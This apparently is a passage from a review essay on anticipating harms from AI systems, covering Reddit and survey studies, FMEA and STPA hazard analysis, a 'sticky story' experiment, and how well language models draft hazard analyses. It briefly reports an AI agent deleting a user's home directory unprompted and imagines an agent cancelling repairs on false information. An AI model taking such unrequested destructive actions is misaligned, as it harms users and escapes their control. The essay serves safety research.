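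The posts about grief peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired the model. The researchers could see the effect within days, much sooner than an expert panel could revise a taxonomy. The posts also suggested remedies, such as advance notice and a way to export old conversations.

Over 70% of the posts were about harm to the person writing. First-person accounts like these are less likely to cover slow or collective harms, and the three MIT areas missing from the Reddit taxonomy include the centralisation of power and the welfare of AI systems. The narrow range of people who use Reddit adds to the bias.

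The filter also excludes posts that don't explicitly mention an AI tool. If the stranded employee wrote an angry post about her building's elevator, the filter would discard it, because she doesn't know that software sets the repair schedule and so wouldn't mention AI. The same problem arises with any system that harms people who don't know it is involved. The elevator company would learn more from the complaints made at its own front desk.

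### Asking the public

Surveys can reach people who have not posted online or spoken to a journalist. *Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) asked 295 people in the United States to imagine uses for a present-day AI system and for a more capable one five to ten years away. Each person chose one use and described its benefits, the harm that misuse or failure could cause, and the effects of never developing it.

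The respondents raised some harms that expert taxonomies had missed or described in less detail, including distrust of institutions and stalled progress. About 6% mentioned that misuse could lead to distrust of institutions, for example patients losing confidence in doctors. Only 2% mentioned stalled progress as a result of misuse. They gave it the highest average severity of any theme, 7.5 on an eight-point scale, but that average is unreliable because it comes from about six people. Respondents rarely mentioned environmental harm or the working conditions of people who label data, which experts had listed, so a team that relied on only one of the two groups would have missed some harms.

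The question about not developing a use adds a comparison that most harm analyses lack. Respondents' ratings of the harm from *not* developing a use were the strongest predictor of whether they wanted it developed. If the elevator company dropped its software, it might go back to servicing every elevator at fixed intervals, and some would break down while technicians inspected others that were working properly. An analysis of the software alone would miss those breakdowns.

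Mun and colleagues recruited equal numbers of people from five ethnic groups and two age bands, which made the sample more varied than most expert panels. However, they all spoke English, lived in the United States and used an online survey platform. They were also imagining harms, so their answers show what people fear or can foresee rather than what has happened to them.

### Harms without a precedent

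The historical sources cannot include a harm that has not yet happened. Even for familiar harms, a lack of recorded cases is only weak evidence that the harm is rare. If the elevator company watches 100 comparable buildings for a year and sees no strandings, the true rate could still be about three per 100 buildings a year. This follows from the *rule of three*, which puts the upper 95% confidence limit at about 3/*n* after *n* independent trials with no events.

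Records of past incidents may not cover the situations that a new kind of system creates. In the *RiskLens* data, autonomous agents made up 1% of the products from May 2023 to October 2024 and 18% of those added from November 2024 to June 2026. The Reddit study found a steep rise in posts about agents' security and privacy failures in early 2026, after companies released tools that could act on a user's computer. One user came back to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. A search of older incidents might have turned up lost data or faulty software, but probably not a program that deletes files without being told to while its user is away.

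Adding records doesn't necessarily solve this problem, because a database can grow without recording the feature that makes a new system dangerous. *RiskLens* could assign each of the newer products a value for all eight of its original attributes, but its makers point out that this doesn't prove that the categories fit.

Suppose the elevator company replaces its scheduler with an AI agent that orders parts and sends technicians by itself. The agent might cancel a repair because a supplier's automated message falsely reports the job as complete. Years of repair records would show how often motors fail and how long people wait, but not this hazard. To find it beforehand, an analyst would have to ask who can now give the agent information, and what the agent might do if that information is wrong.

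## Do practitioners pay attention to the results?

Even an analysis that describes the stranded employee perfectly helps her only if somebody who can change the elevator software reads it and takes it seriously. A company can pay for forms, training and reviewers and still have developers who ignore them.

### Coaching that nobody wanted

Nahar and colleagues encountered this problem at the technology organisation they observed in 2023, where they had come to improve the templates and checklists. They sat in on three governance team meetings, eight project meetings, and four one-to-one sessions between a member of that team and a data scientist. They also interviewed two governance members and three data scientists.

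The governance team did most of what guides to responsible AI recommend. It wrote templates with step-by-step instructions, explained its aims, took people through training materials, monitored progress and answered questions. The data scientists did the minimum: one filled in a system design template but skipped the sections on fairness and validation, and worked only on the data sources she needed for her current task. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if the company made them compulsory. In the project meetings that the governance team attended, responsible AI came up once, in passing, and people worried more about client deadlines.

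Even a diligent data scientist may see a form about harms as a waste of time if she believes that her system cannot hurt anyone. Clearer instructions would help her finish the form sooner, but wouldn't convince her that it matters. The researchers therefore stopped refining the templates and looked for a way to change practitioners' belief that their systems are harmless.

The researchers could not record the meetings, so they relied on notes. They also saw little of the daily work, where people may have talked about harms less formally.

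### Five years of studies on industry practice

The wider research is more encouraging about awareness. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. In the studies up to 2022, many developers had not recognised fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, and some believed their work raised no such issues. In the later studies, even people without a formal role in responsible AI could often explain why it matters. Vaast (2025), for example, interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they described a general shift towards treating AI ethics as important. Companies have also created specialist jobs, and good documentation now counts towards some people's performance targets.

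But people who know a subject is important may not know what to do about it. More than 120 of the 161 papers report a lack of expertise or training, even among practitioners whose job includes responsible AI. Balayn and colleagues (2023) found that many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what they meant, then used the ones they had picked to argue that a model was fair. Such an assessment would look more thorough than a blank form and might be more misleading. More than 120 papers also mention weak support from the organisation.

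The review and the 2023 observations can be reconciled because Deng and colleagues define awareness as recognising that responsible AI exists and matters to the organisation, regardless of whether a person puts it ahead of speed or accuracy. A data scientist can agree that fairness is important and still skip the fairness section because a client is waiting.

The review's methods probably make practitioners look keener on AI ethics than they are. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people at work, and only two ran controlled experiments. People who agree to be interviewed about AI ethics are likely to care about it more than colleagues who decline. Early interviews had the same bias, so the rise in awareness may well be real, but its level is harder to trust. The sample is also narrow, as only nine studies included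 participants from Asia. Three people worked on both the review and the sticky-story paper, so the two sources are not entirely independent.

### First impressions of FMEA and STPA

Teams that skip a form would probably also resist a full hazard analysis. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) asked 30 people at six companies what they thought of two hazard analysis methods, FMEA and STPA. The participants were eleven researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers. All of them already worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, but none was an expert in safety engineering. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then about ten minutes discussing it.

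The participants strongly agreed that both methods would give their work a structure it lacked. At the time, they mostly searched the literature, brainstormed best and worst cases, and designed new tests for every project. They liked FMEA as an orderly version of the brainstorming they already did. Many liked that STPA starts from stakeholders and losses, and one manager liked its list of four ways an action can be unsafe. The same manager thought a control structure would limit the search for risks, which otherwise kept expanding. Such a limit may help people with little time as much as finding more risks would.

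The practitioners also saw gaps in the methods. FMEA gave them no systematic way to think about how people interact with a model, so they wanted to combine it with knowledge of the setting. They asked whose interests should count in FMEA's effects column, the company's or those of users and society. An ethicist warned that STPA would replace social phenomena with inadequate stand-ins. Nobody was sure how either method would work for a general model with no fixed use. FMEA also requires a score for likelihood, but one researcher said that for some future harms you cannot tell whether the likelihood is 10% or 90%.

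The practitioners worried more about the lack of time and expertise. Product teams earn recognition for launches and research teams for publications, and an analysis can delay both. One research manager described having a month to build a dataset for testing a product, with little time to consider what it left out. A product manager called the methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at" and thought companies would need to hire a new kind of person and change what they reward.

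STPA seemed harder to introduce than FMEA. Many participants already knew something like FMEA, whereas STPA was unfamiliar and would need more cooperation between teams. One researcher said that colleagues tend to think linearly, from one cause to the next, and want to intervene somewhere in that sequence. Participants reasonably wanted concrete evidence of STPA's benefits before their companies reorganised around it, but someone has to try the method first to produce that evidence.

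Even a good analysis may reach people who cannot act on it. Ethics reviewers are often outside the product team, and the team can avoid the review where it is optional. A programme manager, describing teams that set their own standards without guidance, worried, "If I'm wrong, am I liable?" Someone worried about liability could see a written list of hazards as protection or as evidence against them.

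These interviews are better evidence of the obstacles that advocates expect than of how an ordinary developer would react to a finished FMEA, because only two participants were engineers. They also date from 2022. If responsible AI work has become as routine as Deng and colleagues suggest, the cultural objection may have weakened since then, though the analysis still takes just as long.

### The sticky-story experiment

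Nahar and colleagues tested a much shorter approach on people who had not sought it out. Volunteers for a study of responsible AI usually care about the subject already, so the researchers advertised a study of machine-learning evaluation in general. From the 291 people who answered, they excluded those who gave suspicious or vague details and those with a strong interest in responsible AI. They recruited 31 people, but the tool failed for two, which left 29.

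Each participant worked on their own project in a session of about an hour, thinking aloud while a facilitator listened. They listed harms and possible remedies under two of Microsoft's fairness goals, one on the allocation of resources and one on stereotyping or demeaning outputs. They had no stories for the first task. For the second, the tool showed each person either two ordinary stories from a single prompt or two sticky stories. The researchers randomised the order of the goals and the type of story.

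| Average per person | Ordinary group, first task | Ordinary group, second task | Sticky group, first task | Sticky group, second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories shown | None | Ordinary | None | Sticky |
| Minutes spent | 7.5 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| Harm categories | 1.23 | 0.31 new | 0.81 | 1.38 new |
| Harm subcategories | 1.38 | 0.54 new | 1.06 | 1.88 new |

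The averages are consistent with groups of 13 and 16 people. If those were the sizes, the 13 people who read ordinary stories added four new categories in total, and the 16 who read sticky stories added 22.

These lists are short by the standards of STPA. A reader of sticky stories spent about eight minutes longer on the second task than a reader of ordinary stories and wrote down one more harm. But for this audience, the relevant comparison is an empty form. Six participants had listed no harms in the first task. The five in the sticky group all listed some in the second task, while the sixth, who read ordinary stories, again listed none.

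Counting only *new* categories somewhat overstates the effect of the sticky stories, because the sticky group named fewer categories in the first task and so had more left to add. Across both tasks, the sticky group named 2.19 categories per person and the ordinary group named 1.54, a gap of 0.65, compared with 1.07 for new categories alone. A clear difference also remained when the researchers adjusted statistically for the first task.

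### What the readers did with the stories

The recordings suggest that readers of sticky stories usually spent the extra minutes taking the stories one at a time and considering whether each could happen in their own system. Readers of ordinary stories mostly skimmed them. One asked whether they could simply copy the most relevant scenario into the form, and another typed that the harms were the ones in the generated scenarios.

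One participant, who worked on code generation, said at the start that they didn't really believe in responsible AI. They spent two minutes on the first task and listed nothing. When they saw the sticky stories, they first called the harm "hypothetically possible, but very implausible". They then conceded that a model could fit English too closely and serve non-English codebases badly, and admitted they hadn't known that such problems counted as responsible AI. Another participant spent seven minutes making general remarks, then 31 minutes with five stories, and ended with specific plans, such as offering specialist guidance in developing regions.

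Two coders also looked for signs of critical reflection in the transcripts, and agreed well (Cohen's kappa of 0.72). Seventeen participants expressed surprise or enthusiasm, including 15 sticky-story readers. Nine sticky-story readers connected the story to past incidents or a wider system, compared with four readers of ordinary stories. Only sticky-story readers challenged assumptions, considered several perspectives or revised their thinking as they talked.

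The surprise count is weak evidence of reflection. The generator makes stories surprising on purpose, so readers' surprise mainly shows that it worked. The references to past incidents are stronger evidence because readers had to supply them from their own experience. However, a coder could often have guessed from a transcript which stories the participant was reading, which may have affected the coding.

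### How far the result holds

Everyone did the task without stories first. By the second task, they had practised, had one fairness goal fresh in mind and were perhaps more tired. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the rise from 5.4 to 16.6 minutes came from the stories and how much came from doing a second task. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the two kinds of story, because both groups read their stories second. The second task took 8.3 minutes with ordinary stories and 16.6 with sticky ones.

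Before anyone had read a story, the sticky-story group was already about two minutes faster on the first task, a difference that was just statistically significant (p = 0.047). Random assignment can produce such a gap in a small study. If these people were unusually quick the first time by chance, they would probably have taken a little longer on the second task anyway, but hardly as long as 16.6 minutes. The difference in second-task time also remained when the researchers adjusted for time on the first task.

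The researchers matched the ordinary stories to the sticky ones in length, so story length doesn't explain the gap. Participants may have spent some of the time reading extra stories, as the one who read five did. Confusion may also account for some of it, since time spent doesn't distinguish confused readers from absorbed ones, but confusion alone wouldn't explain why the same group also found more categories of harm.

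Thinking aloud in front of a researcher also makes people work harder than they would alone. This probably inflated the times in both groups, but not necessarily equally. A polite participant may feel obliged to react to a dramatic story when someone is listening, but could stop reading it when working alone under a deadline.

The experiment also cannot separate the effects of concreteness, severity and surprise, because the sticky stories had more of all three. The researchers suggest that surprise may matter most to people who are indifferent, and severity to those who only follow company rules, but they have not tested this. If a concrete story about an ordinary delay holds a developer's attention just as well, a company could avoid using extremely severe stories, which may distort how likely a harm seems.

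### People who already care

Despite the screening, five of the 29 were champions, who promoted responsible AI without having a formal role in it. The other 24 included two who dismissed the subject and nine who knew little about it but were willing to learn. Six rated it as important but described little past work that reflected this, a gap between awareness and priority that interviews tend to miss.

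Among the champions, Nahar and colleagues saw no substantial difference between the two kinds of story. Four of the five thought carefully about whichever stories they received, and the fifth skimmed the ordinary ones and then found harms independently. This fits the idea that sticky stories mainly help people who need prompting to think about harms.

Eight participants, all of whom had read sticky stories, added several new categories of harm in the second task. Two of the eight were champions, and one of those two had listed no harms in the first task. The study had five champions split between two conditions, too few to show that champions gain nothing. It also provides little evidence about the most hostile developers, because both participants who dismissed responsible AI happened to read sticky stories.

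### Two months later

The researchers hoped for a lasting change in how developers think, which they say could take years to observe. As a modest first check, they wrote to participants two months after the session to ask what they had done since. They left out four of the 29 participants, who had taken part too recently. Nine of the 25 they contacted replied.

Six people from the sticky group replied, and they described definite changes. One was recruiting more varied participants for data collection, another had added safety checks before using new training data, and two had tightened the review or labelling of data. One team had rewritten its terms and conditions to set out safeguards. Of the three who had read ordinary stories, one intended to use AI more responsibly and one had changed nothing. The third had plans but had not acted on them, though they had passed on ideas from the session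 to their company's responsible AI team.

The pattern is encouraging, but it comes from nine people's accounts of their own behaviour. People who had acted on the session had more reason to reply than those who had forgotten it. A data team might also have introduced better labelling anyway. To rule out these explanations, the researchers would have needed records of each project before and after the session, or at least replies from most of the participants.

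They suggest putting the stories into the forms that developers regularly fill in, so that developers are reminded of them with each new project. Lasting change may require repetition, but repetition could also make the stories less surprising, and they depend on surprise. A single session isn't enough to tell which effect would be stronger.

### The healthcare stories

The healthcare experiment by Zhao and colleagues, described earlier, used less dramatic stories and three groups of 15 people. Its detailed results show how the range of harms changed with reading and with discussion. According to the abstract, 79.1% of the harms identified by people without stories concerned privacy and well-being, but that figure also includes loss of a service or benefit.

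| | No stories | Stories only | Stories and discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms listed by the group | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Types of harm named | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Share in the three commonest types | 79% | 61% | 43% |

The groups listed almost the same number of harms, so the stories seem to have changed the kinds of harm people listed more than the number. Reading alone raised the number of types from 7 to 10. Only the people who also had a discussion covered all 17, and four of those types appeared in only one answer each. The paper's full taxonomy has 21 types, and nobody in the study named environmental harm.

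The discussion group had several advantages besides the stories. Its members talked with simulated experts for about 15 minutes and could have written down harms the experts mentioned. Their sessions lasted 45 to 55 minutes, compared with 30 to 45 for people without stories. Both story groups also saw five extra slides on using stories to reason about harms, so even the smaller gain from reading may be partly due to those slides.

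The increase from 7 types to 17 is large enough to take seriously, but the reported significance tests add little support. Their t-values are in the hundreds, which is implausible for 45 people and suggests that the calculation counted computer-generated resamples as extra participants. The researchers also repeated the study with 150 participants simulated by a language model and got a similar pattern. This is hardly evidence about practitioners' attention, because simulated participants have no other work competing for it.

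The study also doesn't show how a company could reach a reluctant developer. The researchers recruited through university mailing lists and community forums, and chose people with previous interest or coursework in ethical AI and model cards (documents that describe a model's uses and limits). These participants were more like champions than like the data scientists who skipped the fairness section.

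### Breadth on paper and breadth in thinking

A longer or more varied list doesn't necessarily mean that the developer has thought more widely. For example, the elevator engineer might read about David, add "unequal access to floors" to the impact assessment and forget about it. The addition is still useful, because a reviewer could act on it and restore the employee's access to the elevator.

A change in the engineer's thinking would show up on a different system. Suppose her next project is software that heats each floor according to how many people usually work there. If she asks, without a story to prompt her, who might be alone on a cold floor at the weekend, she has learned to look for people with low usage on any system. The company would then benefit on every project she works on.

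None of the story experiments directly tested what developers retain from the stories. Nahar and colleagues counted harms while the stories were still available, so their table mainly measures the range of harms people wrote down. In the recordings, readers of sticky stories recalled incidents and questioned their own designs, and only readers of ordinary stories tried to copy the text, which is some evidence that the sticky stories made people think. In the healthcare study, people read the stories before writing, but they wrote about the same kind of product as the stories did. *Farsight* came closer by asking people to find harms in a new program without the tool, though only minutes after the training. A better test would add a third task a few weeks later, on another project and without stories.

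A tool can also require users to make a judgement that they cannot copy from its output. In *Privy*, the tool for privacy risks, users rank the risks themselves. To decide whether the elevator logs' record of empty offices matters more than a record of one person's movements, a developer has to picture who might see each record and what they could do with it. Having a model rank the risks would save that effort but remove the developer's reason to think about them. A hurried developer can still rank the risks arbitrarily, so asking for a sentence explaining the first choice would help.

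## How much of a hazard analysis can a language model do?

Practitioners who considered using FMEA or STPA in their own companies worried mainly about the time and expertise the methods require. A language model can draft much of an analysis in minutes. Whether that solves the problem depends on how much of the draft is correct and how long a person needs to check it.

### The trail app

Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, for much of the STPA of their hiking app. The app consists of written instructions to a chatbot and a connection to a trail database. They chose this app because it seems harmless, like the elevator software.

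The model first suggested stakeholders. The prompts asked for indirect and less common ones, such as local businesses and the organisations that manage trails. It then listed what each stakeholder values and turned each value into a loss, so the users' wish for personalised advice became "lack of personalization". Finally, it listed hazards for each loss.

| Stage | Entries | Reading time at 30 seconds each |
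|---|---|---|
| Stakeholders | 20 | 10 minutes |
| Losses | 145 | 1.2 hours |
| Hazards | 1,159 | 9.7 hours |
| Hazards after merging | 50 | 25 minutes |
| Hazards taken further | 3 | 1.5 minutes |

The model spent a few minutes on the hazards, at a cost of less than two dollars. If the person reviewing them earns $50 an hour, the 9.7 hours of reading cost more than $480, so most of the work has moved from writing to reviewing. Thirty seconds each is a low estimate, because in that time a reviewer can see whether a sentence makes sense but can't check whether the app could get into the state it describes.

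Merging cuts the reading to 25 minutes, but the person supervising the merging can easily accept an entry that is too broad. For example, one of the 50 merged hazards is that the app recommends trails "in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions". This entry combines damage to a habitat with conditions that could kill a hiker, but the app would need a map of protected areas to prevent the first and weather warnings to prevent the second.

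Some entries add little, such as the hazard "system does not support user customization", which mostly repeats the loss it is supposed to explain. Other entries surprised the researchers, who describe the harms they found as ranging from minor and far-fetched to worth addressing.

With the model's help, the researchers found 10 to 15 possible safeguards for each of three hazards: poor personalisation, no central way to monitor the app, and no way for users to withdraw consent. They then picked out the practical ones, changed some and combined others. Doing this for all 50 hazards would produce 500 to 750 ideas to review.

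The analysis became more useful when they applied it to their own solution. They had added a dashboard for monitoring the app. Working through the types of unsafe control action, they noticed that nothing ensured an operator would check the dashboard regularly, or keep checking it after receiving too many notifications. So they added automatic alerts, a procedure for eliminating false alarms, and a monthly check-in with the operator.

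This is a position paper with a worked example. It reports no expert check of the 1,159 hazards and no comparison with a team working without the model, so it shows that the process is feasible but not how well it works.

### Accuracy on STPA and FMEA

Early measurements were mixed. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites two studies. Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64% of a model's responses about hazards, and Charalampidou and colleagues found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions written by GPT-4. When Qi and colleagues tested four models on HAZOP, only 19% to 37% of the models' scenarios were valid. The first two studies date from 2023 and 2024, well before current models.

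*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reported much better results with GPT-4o. In this framework, people choose the losses and hazards and draw the control structure. The model then drafts the unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, which increase in number at each step. A system with 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions (four types for each control action) and 320 loss scenarios (four for each unsafe control action). The software also stores the links between entries.

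For the test, the model received a diagram of an aircraft's wheel brakes from Leveson and Thomas's handbook and wrote 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Annotators familiar with STPA judged 39 of the unsafe control actions correct and useful (78%), 6 correct but useless, and 5 incorrect. They judged 49 of the loss scenarios correct and useful (98%) and the other correct but useless.

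The 98% figure is too high. The prompt included hazards that the handbook uses to illustrate other systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about those. In one, a satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection, which has nothing to do with aircraft brakes. The annotators accepted all 22. Excluding those 22 leaves 27 of the 50 scenarios (54%) that were correct and useful for the system in the diagram. One of the paper's examples of unsafe control actions has a similar problem, since it links a failure to engage the brakes with aircraft flying too close together.

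A second test measured whether the model could link hazards to the losses they cause, using 75 hazard–loss pairs from five handbook examples. Recall was 100% for every system, while precision ranged from 50% to 100%. Perfect recall alone is weak evidence of skill, because a model that links every hazard to every loss also achieves it. In the military aviation example, the reported figures are only possible if the model linked all 21 pairs. The low precision may be partly due to omissions in the handbook. Its radiotherapy example does not link needless exposure of a bystander to physical injury, a link the model reasonably made.

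The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4o may have seen the handbook in training. They also did not count the unsafe actions that the model left out, so the 78% resembles precision and does not measure coverage. Given a diagram of the elevator system, a model could find many ways for the scheduler to go wrong, but a person would still have to add the front desk to the diagram.

There is less evidence on FMEA. Nair and colleagues relied on experts to review and score the failure modes that their language models suggested. *Chat-of-Thought* (2025) has several model agents with different roles discuss and refine an FMEA table, then gives experts an interface for checking it. The paper presents the system as a demonstration.

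*Bringing Order Amidst Chaos* (2025) compared language models with human experts on a related task, preliminary security risk analysis. A general-purpose model classified 47% of the samples correctly and did worse than the experts. A version trained further on the task scored higher than six of the seven experts on every accuracy measure and finished in 18 seconds. These are also older models, but the gap between the two suggests that a result for a general chatbot may not apply to a specialised tool.

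### Describing a hazard and rating it

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, tested nine much newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They compared the output with 3,000 analyses by certified car safety engineers, of which 1,000 formed the test set. All the cases involve the same malfunction, unrequested drive force or torque, but the speed, weather, road and people nearby vary.

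The models first described what could happen and who was at risk. They then rated exposure (how often the situation arises), severity, and controllability (whether people could avoid the harm). Under ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, a fixed table turns the three ratings into a safety class, which determines how strict the later requirements are.

With three worked examples in the prompt, every model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk. This was probably easy because the input already listed the traffic participants and the car's occupants. No model scored above 0.20 for matching the experts' account of how the malfunction leads to a hazardous event. Wu and colleagues say that the models generally describe these events well, which is hard to reconcile with those low scores. Another language model graded the outputs, but its scores correlated strongly with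 those of certified engineers in a sample of 180 outputs.

The models also did poorly at assigning safety classes. The best macro-F1 score, from GPT-5.5, was 0.261 out of 1. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each class and then averages the results, so rare classes count as much as common ones. The engineers who reviewed the dataset agreed with each other about 90% of the time before settling their differences, although they were checking existing ratings, which makes agreement easier.

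Controllability was the hardest factor, with a best score of 0.216, compared with 0.514 for severity. To rate it, an analyst has to picture a particular driver in a particular situation. Severity can also depend on the situation. In Siddique's example, an unexpected arm movement by a robot is a minor problem in a supervised factory cell but could be critical in the home of someone with dementia.

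Asking the models to write out their reasoning first often made their ratings worse. When the engineers had placed a case in a class requiring special safety measures, the models wrongly put it in the class requiring none 14.9% of the time without written reasoning and 41.0% of the time with it. For cases in the highest class in the data, the share rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

A model can get more cases right overall while missing more of the dangerous ones, because the class with no special measures is common in the data and choosing it more often can raise accuracy. One Qwen model's accuracy rose from 24% to 53% when it wrote out its reasoning. Writing out their reasoning did help eight of the nine models estimate how long a car can tolerate the fault before someone must intervene.

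All of this concerns one malfunction in one industry, and a model might do better at rating elevator repairs. Until somebody tests that, a team has better reason to let a model suggest hazards than to let it decide which need attention.

### Plausible causes that are wrong

A plausible but wrong cause is more expensive than an absurd one, because someone may spend money fixing it. Suppose a model writes that an elevator ranks too low because its controller loses data at night. An engineer might replace the controller even though the real cause is low usage.

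Resemblance to expert writing is a poor test of a language model's work. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) compared systems-engineering documents from three language models with a human expert's. The set that scored highest on an automatic measure of similarity to human text still contained three recurring kinds of failure, which often appeared together in the same passage.

Giving the model reliable facts about causes helps. In *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026), a language model wrote reports on engine faults that other software had detected. When the researchers supplied knowledge from an existing FMEA, the reports covered 70.6% of the relevant causal chains, up from 34.3%. The hallucination rate fell by 19.7%. Most hallucinations were references to sensors that were not in the results.

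Nearly 30% of the causal chains were still missing. The test was also about diagnosing known faults, and an existing table helps more with that than with finding hazards nobody has recorded. The elevator company could supply repair records and a description of the ranking formula, but these would help the model explain a worn sensor more than they would help it discover that the employee's complaints never reached the scheduler.

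### Applying STPA to the analysis tool

A tool that drafts hazard analyses can itself contribute to an accident, so Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues applied STPA to such tools, including their own, in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026). The controllers in their analysis are the language model, the automatic checks on its output, a procedure for comparing several models, a gate that controls which reports leave the system, and the engineer on call.

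The researchers went through the four types of unsafe control action for each decision. The hazards they found included:

- a call to the model that nobody logs, so nobody can trace where an entry came from
- a report that goes out by email while validation errors remain unresolved
- parts of one analysis that come from different model versions without anyone noticing
- a system description that someone has tampered with to steer the analysis

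They turned these and similar hazards into eight governance principles and built a safeguard into the software for each. For example, the tool will not export a PDF or send an email while errors remain, unless the engineer records a reason for overriding the block. Engineers can always read the faulty draft, since they need it to fix the errors. Another 21 principles, such as not inventing safety standards and making every constraint measurable, cover the content of an analysis.

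The researchers tested whether the principles follow from the tool's design by having models analyse a description of the tool, then searching the results for phrases that matched the principles. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together produced matches for all eight governance principles and 18 of the other 21. GPT-4o and its smaller version produced matches for three of the governance principles and 12 of the others.

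The models had all 29 principles in their instructions, so some of the matches may only repeat those instructions. Repetition cannot explain all of them, because analyses of a car's emergency brakes under the same instructions produced almost no matches for the governance principles. The weaker pair also found more of the governance principles, an average of 4.7 over three runs, when it had no such instructions. The hazards are apparently not hard to find once somebody decides to examine the tool.

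The second test used 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, such as made-up citations or overconfident conclusions. Adding the 21 content principles to the prompt raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2 and the share of fully safe responses from 10% to 80%. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest had almost no effect. Adding the governance principles made no detectable difference, but they mainly govern logging and exports, which a single question and answer doesn't test.

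Tetteh and colleagues also report that the number of matching principles appeared to jump under the strongest instructions in an early run, but the jump disappeared when they fixed the random settings and ran the test again. They have no baseline from human experts, and their scoring rules reflect their own view of a safe analysis. The tests also do not show whether an engineer using the tool would prevent more harm.

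### Different lists from the same prompt

The same study measured how much the results depend on the model and the run. Given the same instructions for three conventional systems (emergency brakes, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller), GPT-4o found an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 found 183. A longer list isn't necessarily better, but a team that used only one of these models would get a very different idea of how much there was to find depending on which it chose.

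Repeating the analysis with the same model also changed the list. Tetteh and colleagues ran the two GPT-4o models three times on the tool's own description, with and without the written principles.

| | No principles | All 29 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of unsafe control actions | 143 | 97 |
| Variation between runs (standard deviation as a share of the average) | 18.2% | 2.4% |
| Agreement on which principles appeared (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.75 | 0.54 |

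The researchers conclude that the full instructions make the results most stable. This is true of the number of entries, but the principles that appeared varied more between runs. A team that compares only the number of entries could miss this variation.

One safeguard is to run several models and compare their entries. The first version of the comparison found total disagreement because the models used different names for the same controller. Matching entries by shared words solved that problem but missed many paraphrases. Matching by meaning raised the match rate for losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints by 43 to 61 percentage points. These tests show that software can detect overlap between lists, but not that the entries on which models agree are more likely to be right. A hazard that only one model finds may be the most useful entry.

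The tool also prevents one source of variation, which is the model skipping a type of unsafe action by chance. For every control action, the tool creates a slot for each type, and the model must fill the slot or explain why the type doesn't apply. In one test, however, eight replies from DeepSeek V3 broke off early, and the software recorded them as "not applicable", with a note for auditors. A hurried reader could mistake these unanswered questions for hazards that somebody had ruled out.

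### Brainstorming in groups

In most of the studies so far, a model writes and a person checks. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* instead examined groups that brainstormed together and could call on a model. In five workshops, 28 people helped design the assistant, which used GPT-4.1. Another 54 people then took part in ten workshops, half of them with the assistant and half without.

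Each group considered either a chatbot companion or a system for monitoring kidney patients and allocating transplants. Some used a *futures wheel*, in which people write a development in the centre and add its consequences in widening rings. Others used *empathy mapping*, in which they describe what a particular stakeholder sees, hears, thinks and feels. Some of the groups considering the chatbot had no set method.

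The first version of the assistant added ideas unprompted every few minutes. Participants found this intrusive, and one called it "patronising". In the early stages, they wanted hints instead of finished ideas, and only when they asked. They were happier for the model to group similar notes, find real incidents and do tedious work such as transcription. In the final version, the model waited for a request. Teams mostly used it when they were stuck or running out of time, and several participants preferred to come up with their own ideas first.

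Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the model. The risks people thought of themselves were more often about society and the long term, while the model's were mostly about what the AI system could or couldn't do. Some participants worried that the suggestions had replaced ideas of their own. The study can't show whether this happened, because nobody can observe the ideas they would have had without the suggestions.

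For the chatbot, teams with the assistant produced 48% more entries than teams without it, and independent raters found their entries more plausible and their risks more severe. But the entries include benefits and remedies as well as risks. Teams with the assistant listed only 20% more risks for the chatbot (96 compared with 80), and 46 compared with 42 for the kidney system. The paper reports 22% more entries overall for the kidney system, but according to the counts in its table, the increase is 41%.

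Ten workshops are also very few for this design. They covered two kinds of AI system, different brainstorming methods, and groups with and without help, so each combination had only one team. One unusually good team could have produced some of the differences.

Participants who used the assistant for the chatbot reported less anxiety about it and more willingness to recommend it to a friend. The researchers count this as an improvement. In a search for harms, it could also be a warning sign, because a calmer team may stop looking sooner.

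The study offers only weak evidence of a remedy for repetitive ideas. The assistant received the notes already on the board and used a risk taxonomy to look for categories that the group had not covered. Raters found the risks for the kidney system more specific to it, at 1.96 out of 3 compared with 1.75 without help, but saw no clear difference for the chatbot. The researchers did not test these features separately. Hong and colleagues asked their model for less common stakeholders but did not measure the effect, and Nahar and colleagues' clustering discards common themes. We found no safeguard that had been tested specifically against repeated themes in an STPA or FMEA.

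### Who goes first

Keeping a person in charge helps only if that person disagrees with the model when it is wrong. One workshop participant said the group became "less critical of what the tool said" under time pressure. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the model's abilities.

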